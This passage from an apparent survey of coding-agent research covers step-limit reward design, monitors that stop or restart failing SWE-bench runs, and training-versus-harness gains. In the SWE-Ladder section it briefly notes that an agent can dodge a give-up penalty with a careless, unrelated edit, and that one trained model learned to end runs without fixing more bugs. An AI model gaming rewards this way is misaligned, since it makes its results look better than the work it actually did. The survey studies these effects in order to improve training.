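Here $V$ is 1 if the patch passes and 0 otherwise. If a run's isolated copy of the repository doesn't start, the system leaves the run out of the update, since the model didn't cause the failure.

Some teams also leave out runs that reach a limit, which is called masking. According to Song and colleagues, the team behind Together AI's DeepSWE-Preview found that this made training more stable. To see how the options differ, take four runs on the same task. One submits a correct patch, one reaches the limit with a correct patch, and two submit wrong patches. Comparing each run's reward with the average of the other three, as *SWE-Master* does, gives these advantages:

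| Treatment of the run that reached the limit | Submitted, correct | Reached the limit, correct patch | Submitted, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure | +1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Masked, with a reward of 0 | +1.00 | No update | −0.33 |
| Forced submission, full reward | +0.67 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| Forced submission, half reward | +0.83 | +0.17 | −0.50 |

If the run that reached the limit counts as a failure, training discourages everything in it, including the edit that fixed the bug. Full reward would avoid this but give the model no reason to learn to submit. Half reward still reinforces the edit while favoring the run that submitted its patch. As the model improves, training begins to discourage reaching the limit. If a second run submits a correct patch, the advantage of the run that reached the limit drops from +0.17 to −0.17.

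When Song and colleagues tried masking on their own model, the reward kept falling and training collapsed, whereas forced submission with half reward stayed stable. They attribute the difference from DeepSWE-Preview to that model's easier training tasks and to their own model having first imitated long runs. Another possible factor is that masking removes any penalty for looping. A run that loops for 150 steps and ends with a wrong patch is left out of the update, while under forced submission it counts as a failure.

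### Stable training, but longer runs

Forced submission prevented the collapse but didn't shorten the agent's runs. On SWE-bench Verified, reinforcement learning raised *SWE-Master*'s resolution rate from 57.8% to 61.4% and lengthened the average run from about 94 steps to 111. The trained model ran commands and edited files more often, and the most common run length was between 120 and 140 steps.

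The reward helps explain this. It is halved only when the agent reaches the step limit, so a correct patch submitted at step 149 earns as much as one submitted at step 20. An agent learns to finish before the limit but has no incentive to finish much earlier. During training, the harness also shows the model how many steps remain after each step, which makes it easier to use most of the budget and still submit in time.

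Some of the added length was probably useful, since both versions of the model solved many more issues when the step limit rose from 25 to 150, with little further gain beyond 125. The average step counts don't show whether the trained model took its extra steps before it reached the correct patch, while it was still looking for a fix, or afterward, which would mean its termination lag had grown.

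A later experiment suggests many of the extra steps weren't needed. Song and colleagues trained the model further to imitate runs by stronger models that had a tool for finding where a function is defined or used. The average run fell from 111.2 steps to 91.7, and the resolution rate barely changed, at 61.0%. They note that both the tool and the extra training could have shortened the runs.

Other results with outcome rewards are similar. GRPO alone lengthened runs in the *SWE-MILE* experiments. In *CodeMidas*, the trained agent explored the codebase more and checked its work in more varied ways, which are good habits but take extra steps.

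### A penalty for giving up

*SWE-Ladder* (2026) uses a similar reward and adds a penalty for quitting without trying:

| How the run ended | Patch passes | Patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ended it after a successful edit | 1 | 0 |
| Agent ended it without a successful edit | 1 | −0.2 |
| Run reached a limit on steps, text or time | 0.5 | 0 |

The discount for long runs applies only to successes, so it doesn't favor failing quickly over failing slowly. The penalty applies when an agent ends the run without changing anything. Any successful edit avoids the penalty, even one unrelated to the bug, so an agent can still submit a careless patch without incurring it.

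*SWE-Ladder* combines this reward with a teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model that receives part of the human solution during training. The teacher first receives the files and lines that the human fix changed, then the tests the fix has to pass, and finally the patch itself. Training pushes the model toward the words to which the teacher assigns high probability at each step, while GRPO continues to reward the final result. The model works without the teacher at test time.

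The paper compares this method with GRPO alone and with a version that gives the teacher the whole patch from the start. All versions began from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The last column gives the share of runs on SWE-bench Verified that finished normally instead of hitting a limit.

| Harness and training | Issues resolved | Average steps | Finished normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym, untrained | 9.6% | 26.5 | 84.2% |
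| R2E-Gym, GRPO | 10.4% | 82.9 | 36.0% |
| R2E-Gym, GRPO with full-patch teacher | 12.4% | 39.7 | 67.4% |
| R2E-Gym, *SWE-Ladder* | 16.4% | 19.3 | 98.6% |
| OpenHands, untrained | 13.0% | 40.8 | 79.2% |
| OpenHands, GRPO | 11.2% | 56.2 | 78.6% |
| OpenHands, GRPO with full-patch teacher | 12.4% | 15.4 | 99.0% |
| OpenHands, *SWE-Ladder* | 17.6% | 16.6 | 99.4% |

In R2E-Gym, training with GRPO alone tripled the length of the agent's average run and left nearly two thirds of runs unfinished, while the agent solved only four more tasks out of 500. The training went unusually badly. The average reward fell from 0.236 in the first ten iterations to 0.055 in the last ten, and the amount of text the model wrote per run doubled.

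The paper plots the shaped reward for all the methods, so the GRPO model apparently trained with the same discount and penalty as *SWE-Ladder*. If so, those rules weren't enough to prevent the long runs, and the improvement came from the teacher. The discount may have had little influence because the model so rarely succeeded. It halves the reward, but a failed run already earns zero, so a run that fails at the limit scores no worse than one that fails after submitting. The effect of the reward rules is unknown because the paper doesn't test them separately and reports only one training run per method.

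The *SWE-Ladder* model also checked its work more often while taking fewer steps. In R2E-Gym, the share of runs in which the agent successfully reran its reproduction script after its last edit rose from 22.6% to 30.0%. An agent can evidently save steps elsewhere, for example by finding the right file sooner, and still test the final patch.

Fewer steps aren't always a good sign, however. In OpenHands, training with the full-patch teacher cut the average run from 40.8 steps to 15.4, and almost every run ended normally, but the model solved slightly fewer issues than before training. By steps and completed runs alone, this would look like the best OpenHands result, although the resolution rate shows that the model had mostly learned to end its runs without getting better at producing correct patches.

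### Imitation can shorten runs too

Supervised fine-tuning reduced bad endings before reinforcement learning became common for coding agents. In 2024, the SWE-Gym project released one of the early collections of repository tasks with runnable tests and trained models to imitate successful runs. Imitation alone usually reduced the share of runs that got stuck in a loop. Successful runs end with a submission, so the training data includes many examples of an agent deciding that its work is done.

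Song and colleagues found that as they increased the number of imitation training examples from zero to about 60,000, the resolution rate rose from 6.2% to 57.8% and the average run fell from about 115 steps to 94. The reinforcement learning that followed added back most of the steps that imitation had removed.

A model trained to imitate a stronger model's recorded runs can learn to stop too late, because the stronger model may have kept working long after its patch was correct. Reinforcement learning could in principle find a better stopping point by comparing short and long successes on the same task, but only if the shorter one earns a higher reward.

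## Can a separate monitor stop a failing run in time?

A developer can add a monitor that ends runs likely to fail, instead of training the agent to stop. This also works with commercial models that the developer can't train.

Although monitors usually come from supervised learning, what they estimate is closely related to a central quantity in reinforcement learning, the value of a state, which is the expected return if the agent carries on from there. With an outcome reward and no discount, the value is the probability of success:

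$$V^\pi(s)=P(\text{run succeeds}\mid\text{state } s,\ \text{agent continues with policy } \pi)$$

A monitor's failure score is a rough estimate of $1-V$. Reinforcement learning can use such estimates to change what the agent does, whereas a monitor only decides whether the agent continues. A run with a low value can still be worth continuing. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of success, a fix is worth $5 and the remaining steps would cost $0.20. Continuing is worth $0.50 on average, which is more than it costs, so the run should go on even though it will probably fail. The Bayesian controllers described earlier make the same kind of comparison.

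### How StopLoss decides

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor named after the stop-loss order, which automatically sells a falling investment before the losses grow. The researchers began by cutting finished runs by GPT models on 4,867 repository tasks into short windows, each containing the step number and the agent's three latest actions with their outputs.

Each window's label depends on whether the run succeeded. Every window from a failed run gets ABORT. Windows from successful runs get CONTINUE, except at the last two steps, where they get DELIVER. Many of these labels are misleading on their own. If an agent sensibly reproduces a bug at step 5 and writes a bad fix at step 25, the window at step 5 still gets ABORT. But with 61,315 windows, the monitor can still learn which patterns are more common in failed runs.

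The team fine-tuned five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict the label. During a new run, the monitor checks the latest window at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and averages the five models' probabilities of ABORT. It doesn't write any reasoning, which keeps each check to about $0.00024. It also never receives the bug report.

Liang and colleagues set the stopping threshold using 90 successful runs. They took each run's highest score at any check, because a single score over the threshold ends the run. They allowed at most 5% false kills, meaning stopped runs that would have succeeded. Five percent of 90 is 4.5, so they set the threshold just above the fifth-highest score, which would have stopped at most four runs.

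For runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-priced OpenAI model, the monitor's threshold for stopping was 0.876. One SymPy run that eventually failed reached 0.894 at step 17, while the agent was still investigating nested sums. Stopping it there would have saved $0.225 of its $0.306 cost. Another SymPy run failed the hidden tests but never scored above 0.550, because the agent's own tests passed and the run looked ready to finish. A scikit-learn run reached 0.955 while the agent was struggling with a stuck terminal, but the agent recovered and fixed the bug, so stopping it would have been a false kill. For such cases, *When to Intervene?* (2026) proposes instead predicting whether the agent will recover from a particular error by itself.

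### When does stopping pay for itself?

Liang and colleagues tested the monitor by replaying finished runs, so they knew how each stopped run would have ended. The Pro tasks came from only three Python repositories.

| Benchmark and agent | Successes kept | Failing runs stopped | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 303 of 306 (99.0%) | 6 of 119 | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 326 of 326 (100%) | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
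| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 104 of 144 (72.2%) | 30 of 69 | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 of 107 (91.6%) | 21 of 106 | −30.6% |

The 4.5% saving on Verified depends on six correctly stopped runs, so it could easily have been larger or smaller. On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor stopped 40 runs that would have succeeded and 30 that would have failed. The share of issues resolved would have dropped from 67.6% to 48.8%, though the cost per solved task would also have fallen by almost a quarter.

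A short calculation explains how this is possible. Let $g$ be the share of the agents' total running cost that stopping avoids, $m$ the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and $r$ the share of successes lost to false kills. Then

$$\frac{\text{cost per solved task with monitor}}{\text{cost per solved task without}}=\frac{1-g+m}{1-r}$$

The monitor lowers the cost per solved task if $g>m+r$. On Verified with GPT-5.6 Luna, the published figures imply that $g$ was about 7.0%, $m$ 1.5% and $r$ 1.0%, which easily meets this condition. On Pro, $g$ was about 46%, $m$ 0.9% and $r$ 27.8%. This also meets the condition, because the monitor avoided nearly half of the cost, but it lost more than a quarter of the solved tasks.

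Skipping 28% of the tasks at random would also lose about 28% of the successes, leaving the cost per solved task unchanged. The monitor did better than that. But cost per solved task is the wrong measure for a developer who needs a particular bug fixed, because a different fix is no substitute. By the same figures, the monitor saved roughly $11 over the 213 Pro runs, or about $0.25 for each lost fix. Few developers would give up a fix to save that much. The monitor would make more sense with an expensive agent and many interchangeable tasks, such as when collecting successful runs for training.

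A monitor that predicts well can also cost more than it saves. Liang and colleagues asked several large models to judge the same windows. On Verified, Claude Opus 5 ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs better than any other judge or monitor and avoided 16.0% of the running cost. But its calls cost 44.9% as much as the runs, so the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%.

A threshold that works on one benchmark may fail on another. StopLoss ranked GPT-5.6 Luna's runs about equally well on both benchmarks, but the same threshold produced 1.0% false kills on Verified and 27.8% on Pro. The team suggests that one cause is longer runs, which offer more chances to cross the threshold. But the median successful run was 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, a difference of only one check (four instead of three), so most of the increase probably came from higher scores on successful Pro runs. A developer would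 therefore need to set a monitor's threshold on successful runs from the same kind of project before deploying it.

### Using the model's confidence

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses signals the agent's model already produces. At each step, the monitor takes the ten lowest probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, the length of the text, and how much the text repeats the previous step. A set of small decision trees turns these numbers into a prediction. The monitor decides only once, at a fixed step, whether to stop the run, and it uses almost no energy.

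The monitor was designed for agents that run on a laptop, where failed runs drain the battery. The agent, a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved 94 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and its failed runs used twice as much energy on average as its successful ones. Stopping likely failures at step 5 could cut wasted energy by 18% to 19% and lose under 5% of the successes, or at most four tasks. The calculation counts energy spent on runs stopped by mistake as waste. It leaves out energy used after step 60, because no run succeeded after that point and a simple step limit would have saved that energy anyway.

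The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. A system can instead ask the model how confident it is. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), short for experience-driven early termination, does this using summaries of earlier fixes. For a new issue, the system finds the most similar earlier issue and adds its summary to the prompt. After each edit or test, the agent's model rates its confidence that the patch is sufficient, and a high rating ends the run. In harnesses that generate several patches, a very high or very low rating also stops the system from generating more.

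Unlike StopLoss, EET often stops an agent because its patch looks finished, so it can reduce termination lag as well as cut off hopeless attempts. Across three harnesses and two models, it lowered total cost by 19% to 55%. The resolution rate fell by at most 0.2 percentage points and rose by more than 7 in Agentless. A further test in one of the other harnesses, Trae Agent, separated the effect of stopping from that of the summaries. The figures are changes from the plain agent with GPT-5-mini:

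| Version | Resolution rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full EET | 0.0 points | −28.2% |
| Stopping without earlier fixes | −10.4 points | −58.9% |
| Earlier fixes without stopping | +0.4 points | +3.1% |

Stopping produced all of the savings here, but stopping without the summaries lost the agent about one in six of its solved issues. The model's confidence is apparently a poor guide to when to stop unless the model has something to compare its patch with. EET is also a demanding baseline for a trained stopping policy because it achieves its savings with prompts, stored text and a few thresholds.

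### Restarting with the old edits

A monitor that only stops runs can't raise the number of solved issues unless the harness uses the saved computation for something else. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor called FailFast with a restart method called RestartSmart.

FailFast is a monitoring model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps. Its training labels include the final outcome and the share of target tests that the current patch would pass, which the team measured by replaying the agent's commands. Training also compares successful and failed runs on the same task. In use, the monitor ignores the first 20 steps and stops a run only after several high scores.

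With a target of 5% false kills, FailFast saved 20.4% of the tokens used by Qwen3.6-27B, and 14.6% to 16.0% for three other models whose runs it hadn't trained on. A version of AgentStop that could stop at any step saved 12.5% for Qwen3.6-27B. A rule that only counted steps saved 11.4%, so most of AgentStop's benefit in this test didn't require looking at the run's content. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) likewise found that much of the reported performance in failure detection comes from simple patterns, such as failing runs being longer.

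When FailFast stops a run, RestartSmart starts a new one with the same model and a fresh budget. The new agent gets none of the old conversation, but it can view, apply or remove the earlier edits with a command. The edits are not applied at first, and the prompt warns that they may be wrong. To avoid saving a half-finished change, the system lets the old run continue until its edits have settled.

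The team tested this on 100 Verified tasks with five runs each. For restarts, they allowed 25% false kills, because a stricter limit stops too few runs. On Qwen3.6-27B, FailFast stopped 194 of the 500 runs. The published percentages imply that 80 of these would have succeeded and 114 would have failed.

| What happens after the alarm | Would-be successes lost | Would-be failures rescued | Issues resolved | Tokens used |
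|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 66.6% | Baseline |
| Stop only (estimate) | 80 | 0 | 50.6% | −49.0% |
| Restart from nothing | 22 | 23 | 66.8% | +18.2% |
| Restart with old edits | 7 | 33 | 71.8% | +43.8% |

All three treatments follow the same alarms, so the differences come from what happened afterward. Restarting from scratch rescued about as many runs as it lost. Keeping the old edits rescued more runs and lost fewer, but it helped mostly by saving runs that the monitor should not have interrupted. The new agent could often complete a nearly finished fix instead of finding it again.

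Each additional issue solved by restarting with the old edits takes about 8.4 average runs' worth of tokens. The plain agent uses about 1.5 runs' worth per solved issue, and restarting raises this to 2.0. A target of 10% false kills added fewer tokens (30.3%) and gained 3.2 points.

The advantage over restarting from scratch was 5.0 points on Qwen3.6-27B, but only 1.2 to 2.2 points on two other models, where it wasn't statistically significant. The significance tests treat five runs on the same task as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the method with using the same extra tokens for additional full runs and choosing the best patch. That comparison would show whether the monitor is needed.

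### When does a correction do more harm than good?

A system can also try to correct a run without stopping it. In SWE-PRM, a method from 2025, a stronger model reads the run in progress, looks for known types of mistake and adds advice to the agent's prompt. The code was not released, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the method from the paper, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the adviser. Their version raised the resolution rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered the rate of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%. Neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance ($p=0.050$ and $p=0.060$), and a third model's rate barely changed.

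Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple explanation for why the same help could have opposite effects. Let $p$ be the agent's failure rate without help, $r$ now the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

This is positive only if $p>d/(r+d)$. An agent that rarely fails has few runs to rescue and many to spoil. Applying the formula to the counts behind Wang and colleagues' results gives these estimates:

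| Intervention and agent | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Break-even failure rate | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-PRM, Qwen3.5-9B | 63 of 259 | 42 of 241 | 42% | 52% |
| SWE-PRM, Qwen3.6-27B | 24 of 167 | 40 of 333 | 46% | 33% |
| Restart from nothing, Qwen3.6-27B | 23 of 167 | 22 of 333 | 32% | 33% |
| Restart with old edits, Qwen3.6-27B | 33 of 167 | 7 of 333 | 10% | 33% |

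SWE-PRM's break-even point is similar for both models, but only the weaker one fails often enough for the advice to help on balance. Restarting with the old edits has a much lower break-even point because it spoils few successful runs.

Vasudev and colleagues tested interventions on question answering and simulated household tasks, not on coding. Given a random failed run and a random successful one, their monitor gave the failed run a higher failure score 94% of the time (an AUROC of 0.94), compared with 50% for guessing. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On one set of questions, this cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by at least 25 percentage points. The success rate of another model, Qwen-3-8B, fell from 57% to 51% with one version of the method, and to 49% when the system intervened equally often at random moments. Most of the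 harm therefore seems to have come from the interruption itself. The clearest gain was 2.8 points on household tasks, where the agent had failed about 94% of the time.

Even an intervention applied only to the failing runs would have added just 4 to 8 points on the questions. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on about 50 tasks to estimate $r$ and $d$ before using a monitor this way.

### Bad run or hard task?

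A predictor can also reach a high AUROC just by recognizing hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two Django issues that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one issue nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and scores each attempt by its issue's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts, but only 0.50 among attempts at the same issue, because those all get the same score.

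A developer who knows that a task is hard can skip it before the run starts, so a monitor has to add information about the current attempt. Across several collections of repeated runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early monitors had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 at distinguishing failing from successful runs of the same task. Their simulations suggest that early stopping helps an agent solve more tasks on a fixed budget only when the AUROC reaches about 0.84 to 0.93.

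In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and harness. They looked at each run after 20,000 tokens. In the largest collection, 88% of the agents still working at that point had run tests and 33% had edited code. None of their predictors, including a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor adapted from FailFast, could predict which attempts at the same task would succeed.

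They then simulated restarts from scratch, with the old and new attempts sharing one token budget. At a limit of 75,000 tokens, restarting the lowest-scoring half of the runs solved 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points fewer tasks than letting every run continue. Continuing used fewer tokens and solved more tasks than restarting in 216 of the 224 settings they tried. Wang and colleagues' restarts from scratch did slightly better because each new run had a fresh budget.

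The signal gets stronger later in a run, but stopping a run then saves less. In the largest collection, a simple predictor's within-task AUROC rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of runs were still going. Weaker agents may be easier to monitor. For SWE-agent with older Llama models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured a rise from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty.

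These findings make the savings from StopLoss and FailFast harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues ran each agent once per task, so their results can't separate bad runs from hard tasks. FailFast waits longer before stopping and trains on pairs of runs from the same task, which should help it judge individual attempts. But at the 5% target, it caught 30.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's failing runs with the recent steps in its input and 22.8% without them, so much of its success may come from the issue text and the length of the run. Testing FailFast's final version on multiple runs of the same task, at the steps where it stops runs, would show how much it learns from the agent's behavior.

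## How much of the improvement comes from training and how much from the surrounding software?

No published experiment gives a general split between gains from training and gains from the harness, the software surrounding the model. The available comparisons suggest that the split depends on how well the model works with its harness before training. If the model struggles with the harness's tools or rules, training can raise its score a lot, but switching to a more suitable harness can raise it just as much. If the model already handles them well, both gains tend to be smaller.

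### Four scores instead of two

Separating the two effects takes four scores on the same tasks:

| | Plain harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | $S_{00}$ | $S_{01}$ |
| Trained model | $S_{10}$ | $S_{11}$ |

The total gain is then

$$S_{11}-S_{00}=\underbrace{(S_{01}-S_{00})}_{\text{harness alone}}+\underbrace{(S_{10}-S_{00})}_{\text{training alone}}+I$$

The remainder $I$ is the interaction. It is positive if training and the harness make each other more useful, for example because the model learns to use a new tool. It is negative if they fix the same problem. For example, an agent that fails to submit needs either a harness that ends the run for it or training that teaches it to submit, and having both adds little over having one.

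All four cells need equal limits on steps, text and cost per run, and the same number of attempts. Development effort should match too. If one team trains a model on thousands of tasks, whoever writes the prompt for the untrained model should be able to tune the prompt on those same tasks.

Most reports fill only two cells. Golubev et al. and Together AI each compared a model before and after training in one harness, which fills one column. Teams that improve harnesses usually compare two of them using a commercial model they can't train, which fills the top row. Filling the whole table is expensive because it requires a full training run and tests in both harnesses.

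Kim and colleagues' results for FrogNano fill the table if mini-SWE-agent counts as the plain harness and their own harness, Leaf, as the improved one. Training alone added 12.6 percentage points, switching the untrained model to Leaf lowered the score by 4.4 points, and the interaction was +9.5 points. Leaf performed worse than mini-SWE-agent before training but better afterward, most likely because the model had been trained in it.

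### Changing only the harness

*LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) improves a harness purely through prompting. It starts from mini-SWE-agent's plain command line and adds instructions for writing small scripts to use as tools, plus a prompt after every step to consider whether a new tool would help. One model wrote an editing tool that prints a warning when the text to be replaced isn't in the file, whereas the usual shell command still reports success.

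| Model | Tasks | mini-SWE-agent | With self-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | All 500 | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | All 500 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All 500 | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | All 500 | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | Sample of 50 | 44.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Sample of 50 | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sample of 50 | 62.0% | 76.0% |

On the full benchmark, the gains were 3.2 to 4.8 points, similar to the 3.6 points that reinforcement learning added to the already fine-tuned *SWE-Master*. The cost per task barely changed, except for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it rose from $0.56 to $0.68.

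The weakest model, GPT-5-nano, went from 22 solved tasks to 7. Xia and colleagues found that it didn't understand the tools' purpose and often got stuck in a loop. The sample of 50 tasks is small, and it clearly exaggerates the benefit for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gained 14 points on it and 4.8 on the full benchmark. But a loss of 15 tasks is hard to attribute to chance. A prompt that helps strong models can evidently harm a weak one, so the top row of the table has to use the model the team plans to train.

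*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses using ten models on 274 tasks, which include office work as well as software engineering. Each task has several parts, and the score gives partial credit. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose.

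Part of the gap arises because Qwen3.8-27B kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models read files through the shell. A developer could fix this by adding the tool to Goose or by training the model to use the shell, so fixing the same failure could count as a harness gain in one paper and a training gain in another. These calls affected only 33 of the 261 Goose runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, so they can't explain the whole gap. In other runs, the model worked out the right decisions but never wrote them down as a plan or acted on them.

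Spending more didn't reliably improve results. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the Nanobot harness cost almost three times as much per task as OpenClaw, but the agent fully completed 24.8% of tasks in Nanobot and 31.0% in OpenClaw.

Stronger models generally varied less between harnesses in this test, but there are exceptions in other tests. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 stayed within 0.9 points across four harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) cites Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard scores for GPT-5 of 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex CLI.

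Anthropic makes Claude Code and OpenAI makes Codex, so both results fit the idea that a company's models do best in its own harness, perhaps because the company trained them in it. However, Yao and colleagues found no such advantage for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower in Codex than in five of the six other harnesses.

The choice of model still matters more than the choice of harness in many comparisons. In *Harness-Bench*, the models' averages across harnesses ranged from about 53 to 71 points on these tasks, while the harnesses' averages over all models and tasks ranged from 59.7 to 66.3. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites another analysis with the same pattern. But models also differ in size and training data, so a gap between them doesn't measure what reinforcement learning contributes.

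### Training one model in four harnesses

Training software used to run the agent's steps itself, so a team that wanted to train in another harness had to rewrite that harness first. Some harnesses are closed programs that outsiders can't rewrite. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the rewrite by placing a proxy program between the harness and the model.

The harness runs unchanged but sends its requests to the proxy. The proxy passes each request to the model in training, records the exact tokens of the prompt and the reply, and returns the reply in the format the harness expects. After the run, the system tests the patch and turns the recorded requests into training data. If a prompt continues the previous one, the system joins the two into a single record. If the harness has shortened the history or started a second agent, the system begins a new record. In one test, joining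 records cut the time for three training steps from 190 minutes to 35.

Xu and colleagues used GRPO to train four copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the same 293 tasks, each in a different harness. They then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in:

| Harness | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 points |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 points |
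| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 points |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 points |

The gain depends mostly on the starting score. In Codex, the untrained model solved almost nothing, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its unfamiliarity with the tools and the way of submitting patches. In Qwen Code, which suits Qwen models, the trained model solved only three more tasks out of 500.

The 22.6-point gain looks less impressive next to the other rows. After training in Codex, the model still solved fewer issues than the untrained model did in Claude Code, Qwen Code or Pi. A developer free to choose the harness would have gained more by switching than by training, but training still helps a developer who has to use Codex.

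The untrained model's score varies even more across papers. Kim and colleagues started from the same model, and before any training it scored from 3.8% to 43.8% across the seven harnesses in the two papers. The teams may have set different limits on steps and text, so the harness may not explain the whole range. Still, the best trained score in the table, 40.4%, is lower than the untrained model's score in a very simple harness used by Kim and colleagues.

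Success during training rose much more than the benchmark scores. In Claude Code, the average reward went from 28.8% in the first ten training steps to 67.0% in the last ten, but the benchmark score rose by only 4.8 points. Ten steps cover 40 tasks, so the reward averages are rough. Even so, much of the improvement on the training tasks apparently didn't carry over to the benchmark.

Xu and colleagues tested each trained model only in its own harness, so we can't tell whether the Codex-trained model improved at coding or debugging, or mostly became familiar with Codex. Testing it in Pi would help distinguish the two, because better coding or debugging should help it solve more issues there too.

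### Do the gains carry over to other harnesses?

*OpenForgeRL* includes this test, but on everyday office tasks, such as reading email or updating a support ticket, rather than coding. The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking first to imitate a stronger model and then with GRPO. One version trained only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight harness, and another trained on the same tasks in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex.

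| Training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three harnesses | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

If Codex is the plain harness and ZeroClaw the improved one, the first two rows fill the four cells. The gain from the untrained model in Codex to the trained model in ZeroClaw is 33.8 points. Switching the harness alone adds 20.3 points, training alone adds 4.6, and the interaction between the two accounts for the other 8.9.

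Training in all three harnesses raised the score in Codex from 12.2% to 32.5%, the same score the untrained model got in ZeroClaw. The comparison puts Codex at a slight disadvantage, because the team could add the benchmark's special tools to ZeroClaw directly but had to describe them to Codex in instruction files.

Between a quarter and a third of the gain from training in ZeroClaw carried over to the two harnesses the model hadn't trained in, compared with more than half for FrogNano. Training in several harnesses helped most in Codex and even raised the ZeroClaw score slightly.

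These gains combine imitation and reinforcement learning. The team measured the two stages separately for the version trained in several harnesses, and reinforcement learning added 4.0 points in ZeroClaw, 4.2 in OpenClaw and 11.4 in Codex on top of imitation. It changed how the model used its tools. In ZeroClaw, general shell commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of tool calls as the model made more use of the tools built for each service. In Codex, the model more often reread what it had written to check it. Knowing which tool to use is partly specific to a harness, but checking one's work should help in any of them.

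A model can also solve far fewer tasks when moved to an unfamiliar harness. For *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected about 107,000 recorded runs of stronger models on repository tasks, using mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. They trained a separate model on the runs from each harness and tested both models in both harnesses. The models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified when the training and test harnesses matched, but only 19.0% to 28.0% when they didn't, according to results quoted in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

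A mismatch therefore lowered the score by at least 25 points. By comparison, Peng and colleagues raised one model's score from 64.3% to 67.5% by applying reinforcement learning after imitation, with mini-SWE-agent as the harness throughout. The mismatch figures come from imitation, where a model copies the exact commands of one harness, and reinforcement learning may depend less on the harness. Still, a team that tests a model in only one harness could be misled. It could conclude that training had failed if that harness differs from the one used in training, or mistake familiarity with the harness for coding skill if it is the same.

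A new harness can raise the score. Peng and colleagues also trained an assistant for everyday tasks. Given three attempts at each task, it solved 59.6% of tasks at least once in a simple harness and 73.9% when they paired it with ZeroClaw at test time.

### A controlled study with five harnesses

Le and colleagues designed an experiment to measure training gains and harness differences side by side. They collected runs on training tasks in four harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate successful runs, then applied reinforcement learning to 5,543 recorded runs on 183 tasks, using two variants of GRPO called Within and Cross. They tested every version of the model on SWE-bench Verified in the four training harnesses, with two attempts per task, and in a minimal fifth harness that they had not used in training.

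| Version | Aider | SWE-agent | Qwen Code | OpenHands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.59% | 4.04% | 7.44% | 8.13% | 5.55% |
| After imitation | 1.97% | 4.85% | 7.44% | 8.53% | 5.70% |
| After RL, Within | 1.66% | 5.86% | 6.94% | 10.24% | 6.18% |
| After RL, Cross | 2.70% | 5.35% | 7.44% | 10.34% | 6.46% |

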